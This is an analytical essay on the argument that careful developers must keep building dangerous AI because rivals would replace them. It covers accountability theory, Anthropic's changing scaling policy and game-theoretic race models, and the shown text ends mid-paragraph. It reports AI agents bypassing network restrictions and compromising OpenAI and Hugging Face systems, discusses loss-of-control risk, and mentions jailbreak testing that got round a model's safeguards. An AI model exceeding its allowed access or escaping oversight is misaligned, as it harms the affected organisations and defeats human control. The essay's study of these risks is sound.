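# Democratic accountability and the development of dangerous AI at home and abroad

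## What is the argument, and what does it mean for an AI developer to be accountable?

The replacement argument is that if a careful AI developer slows down or refuses to build a dangerous system, a less careful one takes its place, so holding back alone makes things worse. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the few organisations that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known in the United States and Britain; DeepSeek and Moonshot are among those in China. Company leaders use the argument to explain why they keep building a technology they themselves describe as hazardous, and governments use it to explain why they hesitate to slow their own companies down.

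Anyone who makes the argument has to rank developers, often by how accountable they are. An elected government, or a company under its laws, supposedly has to answer for its actions in ways an authoritarian state does not. How much this difference matters depends on who can hold whom accountable, for what, and with what result.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

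1. Someone will build dangerous AI, whatever any one developer does.
2. If a careful developer holds back, a less careful or less accountable developer takes its place.
3. The world is worse off with the less careful or less accountable developer in that place.
4. Therefore holding back alone makes things worse, and a careful developer should not do it.

The conclusion applies only to unilateral restraint: slowing, pausing or refusing a use of AI when rivals do not do the same. A developer can accept the whole argument and still want all developers to slow down together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026).

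Critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) deny that anyone has to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match the median human at any cognitive task. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to slow or stop developing. They also object that a few people at very few companies now make the choice about AI for everybody.

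Whether a rival would take a developer's place is a question of fact, but "taking the place" is vague. It can mean winning the developer's customers, hiring its researchers, reaching a given capability first, or having its influence when legislators write the rules. A company that pauses might lose all its customers to a competitor without that competitor reaching any dangerous capability sooner. Even if the world does come out worse, concluding that the developer should not pause requires the moral assumption that a developer ought to judge its conduct by the total result, including what others do in response.

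### Company against company, democracy against authoritarian state

The domestic version of the argument concerns rival companies within one country. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe the position in *Who Can Say No?*, each company can slow itself but not the others, so a company that pauses could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They add that the same is true among countries.

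In the foreign version of the argument, the careful party is a democracy, or the companies under its laws, and the party that would replace it is an authoritarian state, in practice nearly always China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, states this version clearly. It argues that the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that this responsibility "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

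Under a national law that slowed every company in the country, the domestic version of the argument would no longer apply, because no domestic rival could step in. Opponents of the law could still use the foreign version and argue that China would carry on regardless. Amodei acknowledged this link when he wrote, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down among themselves.

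The grounds for ranking developers depend on whether they are in the same country. Two American companies are subject to the same Congress and federal courts, so they differ little in accountability, and any claim that one is safer has to rest on its caution, its skill and its leaders' intentions. Between the United States and China, the claimed difference is in institutions. Elections are therefore irrelevant to whether one American company is safer than another, and citing a country's most cautious firm does not defend its whole AI industry.

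### What "dangerous AI" covers

Four dangers matter here. Models may help people carry out biological or cyber attacks that they would otherwise lack the skill for. People may lose control of AI systems, which would then act against the wishes of their developers and users without anyone managing to correct or stop them. Governments may automate repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI could remove that dependence. Finally, AI may speed up its own development. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. As models speed up the building of their successors, people have less time to check each new one.

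Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until after an audit in July.

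The builder's identity matters more for some of these dangers than for others. The danger of a tool of repression depends almost entirely on who holds it. A system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it, and in that case the builder's skill and patience probably matter more than its country's system of government. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that in January 2026 Amodei urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, two demands that are in tension.

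Three technical terms help explain whether a rival could catch up with a developer that stopped. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models, which is why the United States restricts sales of the best chips to China. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, often with very little compute, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower copy some of a leader's abilities without repeating all of the leader's research.

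### Accountability as a relation

Politicians use "accountable" loosely, as a word of praise. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, wanted a meaning narrow enough to test. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

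The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, sanctions must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information.

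Much of what is called accountability fails this test. A company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but no particular body has to scrutinise the report or act on it. A company that consults the public before training a model invites participation, which is not enough for accountability either. Lazar and Pascal similarly argue that AI companies' experiments with "democratic inputs" fall short of democratic control because the company still decides where to accept them. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the test to record-keeping inside AI laboratories. A record of who approved a release makes that person answerable, they argue, but accountability begins only when that person's explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

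O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) think the scheme is too narrow because people also hold one another to account outside any forum, including through everyday exchanges. They have a point, since colleagues' disapproval can restrain an engineer when no regulator is watching. But outsiders would find this pressure hard to observe, let alone rely on, and the replacement argument requires them to rely on a great deal.

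Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, which is a more serious limit for dangerous AI. The prospect of being judged can change what people do beforehand, but it does not stop anyone willing to take the risk. When harm is irreversible, as in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start, a society also needs powers that work in advance, such as a regulator's power to refuse a licence. Bovens classes such powers as control, a wider category than accountability.

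Accountability is democratic when its final judges are voters, acting through elections, legislatures, courts and a free press. In Bovens's account, voters hand power to representatives, who hand much of it to ministers, who hand tasks to civil servants and agencies. Each explains its conduct to whoever gave it power, back to the voters, who can choose somebody else. A board of directors can hold a chief executive accountable, and a ruling party can do the same to a laboratory, but neither form of accountability is democratic.

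### People who bear the risk and have no vote

An engineered virus can spread to people who have no vote in the country it came from. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) addressed this kind of problem well before the present AI race. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, they distinguish two views of who is entitled to judge the powerful. The delegation model gives that right to the people who entrusted them with power, and the participation model gives it to the people their actions affect. In a national election these are largely the same people, because voters both grant the power and live under its results. When the results cross borders, they also affect people who did not grant the power.

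Firms and states hold power over outsiders who never granted it. Managers answer to stockholders, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm profits at other people's expense. Even democratic governments, which answer to their citizens, are biased against noncitizens. Grant and Keohane use the example of the Iraq war. In early 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its attack was legitimate. But the American government did not depend on their money and had strong support at home, and it went largely unpunished.

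Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability depend mostly on delegation, so outsiders can seldom use them against a foreign company or a great power. Outsiders are left with the other three, which work through markets, the opinion of peers and public reputation. Consumers can boycott a company with a famous brand, but a powerful state has less to fear. Neither force nor economic pressure alone counts as accountability, because holding someone to account requires standards and a right to judge that both sides recognise. By that reasoning, a country that cuts off a rival's supply of chips constrains the rival without holding it to account.

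Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would not work either. On that principle, as Grant and Keohane observe, anybody who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, concluded that the real dispute is usually over "accountability to whom?". That question matters for the foreign version of the replacement argument. An American can hope to vote out a government that handles AI badly, but a Kenyan or an Indian can vote out neither the American government nor the Chinese one, and so has less reason to treat the American government as accountable. They still have some reason to, because democratic states and multilateral organisations are, in Grant and Keohane's assessment, the only bodies in world politics that consistently face accountability of both kinds.

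### Responsible and accountable

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from two meanings of "accountability", which *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes. One is a virtue, a willingness to act openly and fairly. The other is a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. The virtue is more plainly called responsibility, and it depends on character and intention, while accountability depends on institutions. People were already arguing over which to trust around 1940, when Carl Friedrich wanted civil servants to respond to commonly felt needs and Herman Finer insisted that they obey the government of the day.

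Assigning responsibility to someone does not create a forum. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It also warns that competition gives developers reasons not to act on that responsibility unless somebody outside constrains them.

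Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview shows the difference between acting responsibly and being accountable. In April 2026 the company kept the model from general release and gave it to selected partners. Anthropic reports that the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Most people would call that decision responsible. In Bovens's terms, the actor is Anthropic and the conduct is its choice of who may use the model, but a forum is harder to find. Directors and investors could question the choice, but they are inside the company or own it. Journalists and researchers could judge Anthropic's public explanation, but the consequences they could impose were mostly reputational. The law provides some accountability. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that fail to, but, as *The Conscience Fallacy*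 (2026) points out, it creates no new liability for harms that AI causes.

The US Commerce Department later ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order is control rather than accountability, because it can take effect without the company explaining its conduct or anyone judging it. The department is itself accountable to several forums, since Congress can summon its officials, companies can sue it, and voters can remove the party in power. These checks don't guarantee good judgement. If an elected government turned a model like Mythos Preview on a foreign power's networks before anyone had tested how far the damage would spread, the attack would be reckless even if every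 part of Bovens's scheme were present. Legislators could question the ministers, courts could rule against them, and voters could remove them, but foreigners harmed by the attack, such as patients in a hospital whose computers failed, could not vote that government out.

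## Who makes the argument, and what have they done because of it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written some version of the replacement argument into their safety policies. Anthropic has changed its policy the most because of it. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It also uses the foreign version of the argument when it asks the American government to keep advanced chips from China.

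In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls wondering, years before Anthropic existed, whether to work on AI at all. He rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build it and the societies that govern it can change the odds. When many actors can build powerful AI, he writes, "the 'how' matters enormously". Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. The risk that people lose control of the model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a reason to care who builds AI, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would take Anthropic's place if it stopped.

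### The promise to pause and its exceptions

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level came with measures to stop people stealing or misusing a model. Anthropic committed to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could put those measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

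Anthropic gave its rivals little weight in that first version. It said in a footnote that it would judge the danger of its models as if no other company had advanced AI. It wrote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose one too, and that reasoning otherwise would invite a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor cutting corners would have fallen far short of this standard. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible.

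Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much wider, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By May 2025, the exception applied if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In 2023 Anthropic had rejected this reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what rivals' models already create. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. The wider exception appeared in a footnote, and the promise to pause stayed in the main text.

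### Version 3.0 and the collective action problem

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins from what the company calls a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so one developer's caution cannot keep it low. Under the policy's reasoning, if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would decide how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones could no longer contribute much to making AI safe. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but that it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

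Anthropic therefore keeps some of its old commitments whatever its rivals do, such as its existing protections against helping novices make chemical and biological weapons. Others, such as security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will advocate but will not promise to follow alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

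In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting, but its tests did not show clearly whether any model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that no company could achieve some of the security it might need, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest of its standards for protecting AI models "currently not possible".

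A company with no rivals would also struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could not buy security that does not exist, but it could wait. Without the fear of falling behind, being unable to make a model safe would not be a reason to continue. The decision therefore still depends on the replacement argument, even though more of the announcement is about the other problems.

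Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against misuse, which it put into service in May 2025, and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed since 2023. This record complicates the case for the change, because the replacement argument depends on rivals behaving the same way whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic's promises could raise other companies' standards, withdrawing one may lower them.

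### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In Appendix A, the company makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic's strictest promise applies when it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. In that case, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

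Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic's overall level of protection matches or exceeds theirs, as best it can judge. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that case.

Anthropic promises less if only one competitor has a better safeguard. If there is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This promise is the easiest to trigger, because it requires neither a highly capable model nor good behaviour from the rest of the industry.

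The two promises to delay closely follow the replacement argument. If no competitor is near, nobody can take Anthropic's place, so it has no reason to hurry. If all its competitors are careful, whoever takes its place will do no worse. Anthropic has promised no delay in the situation most likely to tempt a company to cut corners, where several developers are level and at least one of them is careless. For cases the appendix does not cover, it writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It also concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards.

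Anthropic has a procedure for going ahead in that middle position. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by its small share of that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve the risk report. Ordinarily the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it.

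### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

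On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports finding no separate announcement. The company based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that time was low.

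Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for several kinds of safety work. Anthropic plans ambitious research into defending its models against the best-resourced attackers. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also assess Claude's behaviour systematically and report on its progress, subject to outside review. Anthropic had already completed one item. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished building an automated system in October that finds ways round its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system with the outside hackers it pays to do the same.

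The list does not include a pause. For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer show that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had expected the change to make this difference. He said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross a similar threshold in the old policy within two years. He thought that admitting it would have forced the company to pause or slow down on its own, possibly for years, because it could not protect its models from state-backed thieves in time. The thresholds are not identical, and version 2 had an exception for careless rivals that Anthropic could have used. Still, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reported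 the kind of finding it had once tied to a pause, and it carried on.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the finding brings Anthropic to having to act on the promises in Appendix A. Anthropic would have to delay if it expected to build a highly capable model very soon and had clear evidence that nobody else would. But it did not name the future models it had in mind or say when it expected them.

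### A lead for democracies

The foreign version of the argument has led Anthropic to ask for government action rather than change its own conduct. In its *2028* paper of May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American developers were several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that they should extend that lead to 12 to 24 months. It asked Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asked them to punish Chinese developers that secretly distil American models and to promote exports of American AI.

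The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the US government has taken these steps, and China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, so companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of the top thirteen had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

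Anthropic also supports talks with China on AI safety, and expects them to be most productive when the United States has a large lead in capability, because the lead would give it more influence over how China handles safety. Karnofsky similarly argues that the company ahead in a race can most credibly offer a draw. But a large lead could also make agreement harder. A government that is far behind may suspect that a safety agreement is meant to keep it there, and Anthropic's proposal to widen the gap by restricting chips gives China grounds for that suspicion.

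The larger difficulty is that a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it to slow down. A two-year American lead over China would not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI or Google. Each company would still fear the others, and the promise in Appendix A to delay when in the lead would not apply, because it requires a lead over every competitor, including American ones. In the favourable version of 2028, several American laboratories share the frontier while the gap with China is still growing. The *2028* paper explains how to gain time for safety, but the American government would probably have to make the companies use that time.

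### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI included an exception in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

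These conditions are stricter than those in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, under which a rival merely on course to pass a threshold could be enough. Staying ahead of a careless developer is still a low bar. If several companies adopted the rule and each promised only to be somewhat better than the worst of them, their standards would fall along with the worst company's.

Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, since safeguards at one company do less good when others lack them. Google DeepMind could rely on this even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

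None of the three leading Western developers has an unconditional commitment to stop if it cannot make a model safe. Only Anthropic had something close to one, and it gave that up.

### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. By their account, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could leave the promise in place but invoke the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its share of the risk was small even if it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain a commitment the company would not honour. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

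They still see a drawback, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises, without copying the regular risk reports and published safety goals that it introduced in exchange. Those reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

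Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more even if the replacement argument is right. It could have committed to minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Neither step would have given a rival the lead. They also write that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has.

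Karnofsky thinks the promise to pause was a mistake from the start, because it put Anthropic under constant pressure to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous. The opposite conclusion would have been very damaging to the company, though he does not believe that it actually reached unreasonable conclusions. The promise also set engineers security goals they could not realistically meet. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals to absolute ones that a company will abandon under pressure. He does not rule out a lone pause in the future, but he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise. He argues that pausing alone now would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He sees Appendix A mainly as a statement of intentions.

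Karnofsky gives an insider's opinion on the central question of fact. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning, but he does not name them. He may well be right, but companies eager to benefit from a pause would not necessarily reach dangerous capabilities any sooner, or do more harm when they did. His stronger point is that the prospect of a costly pause can distort a company's assessment of its own models, whatever its rivals do. But if that is true, the prospect of lost revenue can distort the assessment too, and withdrawing the promise to pause does not remove that pressure.

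Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. People who trusted the company more because of the promise now have reason to discount its newer promises, including the one to delay if it is in the lead.

Anthropic's commercial position makes its reasons harder to judge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's October filing, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, although Amodei had called in September for the industry to do so. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

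Someone who holds the replacement argument could agree that Anthropic is racing to build a technology it warns about but deny that this is a fault. If others will build self-improving AI regardless, warning about it and trying to build it first are consistent, and the company would be wrong to stop alone. This defence is hard to test from outside, because a company that sincerely believed the argument would have made much the same choices since February as one that simply wanted to win. The promise to pause was one of the few commitments that could have distinguished the two, because keeping it would have meant giving up the company's lead.

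## When is "someone worse would do it anyway" a good reason to go ahead?

A developer can sincerely believe that someone worse would build dangerous AI anyway and still be wrong to conclude that it should go ahead. Even if it is more careful than its rivals, it may make a catastrophe more likely by taking part in the race. And even if it makes a catastrophe less likely, some philosophers deny that this justifies helping to build something so dangerous.

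### A worked example

Suppose that two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system, and that whichever finishes first determines how safe the system is. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. The careful company has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and its system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident. If the rival wins, that chance is 15 per cent. With the careful company in the race, the total risk is

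0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%.

If the careful company leaves, the rival wins for certain and the risk is 15 per cent. Staying lowers the risk by six percentage points, so the replacement argument holds.

This assumes that both companies take the same precautions with or without a competitor. Suppose instead that competition makes them hurry, so that the careful company's system carries a risk of 8 per cent and the rival's 20 per cent. Left alone, the rival would take more time and its risk would be 12 per cent. Staying now gives

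0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%,

while leaving gives 12 per cent. The careful company is still much safer than its rival and still more likely to win, but the world is slightly better off without it. To break even, it would have to win two-thirds of the time.

The rival might also fail to finish if the careful company leaves, perhaps because it relied on distilling the leader's models. With the first set of numbers, if the rival had only a 50 per cent chance of ever finishing alone, leaving would give a risk of 7.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for staying. Staying is safer only if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to finish alone, so "somebody else would probably do it" may not be enough to justify staying.

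A small difference in care is also a fragile basis for the argument. If the rival's risk were 6 per cent, staying would lower the total risk from 6 to 5.4 per cent, and a little extra haste on either side would cancel the benefit.

Haste matters partly because safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range its developer can handle. Safety research widens that range. If tests show that capabilities are about to exceed it, the developer has to hold back, which is hardest in a race. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability before the next one arrives. A rival that finishes three years later because nobody was racing it might therefore be safer, even if its managers cared no more about safety.

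### *Racing to the Precipice*

The worked example assumes that competition makes companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives this effect from the competitors' incentives.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small.

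A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning, rather than letting an equally safe rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

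*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two matters. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far ahead can afford to be careful and a team that is barely ahead cannot. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

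| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams nearly always make things worse. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and his co-authors found it more surprising that teams are safest when they know no team's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

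In the model, a team can lower the risk by leaving the race. If one of five ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 drops out, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If one of two teams drops out, the other has nobody to race and can take full precautions. Leaving helps because the teams all have the same values and cut corners only to win. Real rivals may be careless for other reasons, which the model leaves out, so it cannot refute the replacement argument. It does show that competition can make a careful company careless without changing its values.

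Enmity also makes the argument partly self-fulfilling. A developer that considers its rivals dangerous has a high *e*, which in the model leads it to take more risks itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) gives an example with states, in which the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A US government that considers a Chinese success as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because building carries the lower risk.

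The conclusion changes if the government considers Chinese dominance only a quarter as bad as extinction. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected loss from holding back would equal that of a 6.5 per cent chance of extinction, less than the 10 per cent chance from building. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton's extreme view on this question. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

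### Restraint by one company in newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more detailed economic model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though each expects to be worse off if anyone succeeds.

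Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines what one company's restraint would achieve. In the main example, three equally careful companies each devote half their compute to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. One of them then cuts this research to almost nothing. The other two also slow down, from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, rather than rushing to fill the gap. The risk falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule made all three cut their research as deeply, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. Acting alone, the company achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would.

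The percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also works through a case with 25 per cent. Rivals can speed up instead of slowing down if the restraint is slight and the prize for leading is small compared with what each company would be worth anyway. Still, the example shows that lone restraint may do some good even when it achieves much less than joint restraint, a distinction people often miss. The replacement argument requires lone restraint to do harm, and in Gan's example it does not when rivals are equally careful.

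People may not behave like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds. In each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more. Each unsafe move raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

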